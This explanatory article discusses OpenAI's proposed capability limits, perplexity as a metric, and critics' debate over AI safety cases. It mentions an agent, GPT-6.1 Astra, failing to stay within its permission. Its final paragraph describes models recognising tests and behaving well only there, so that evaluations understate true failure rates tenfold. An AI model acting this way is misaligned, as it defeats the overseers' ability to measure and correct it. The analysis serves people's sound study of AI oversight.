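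On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's proposal that companies prove their safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI left open how to enforce this. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of √(2 × 8), or 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an agent will stay within its permission, the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

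### What critics think safety cases cannot show

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing hazards throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead rely on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start each safety case before training and continue it until they withdraw the model. OpenAI's guidelines take a step toward this by covering training.

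Feakins and colleagues also answer two criticisms from AI safety research. Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that testing can stop once a developer has a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence throughout a system's life, so testing continues. They accept that a bad safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

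Even a well-made safety case needs a standard for "safe enough". Aviation has its billion-hour limit, but governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out. Without an agreed level, developers may set their own. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

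Capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that landing systems don't have. OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to watch for this. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests would show a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. Running more of them would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.
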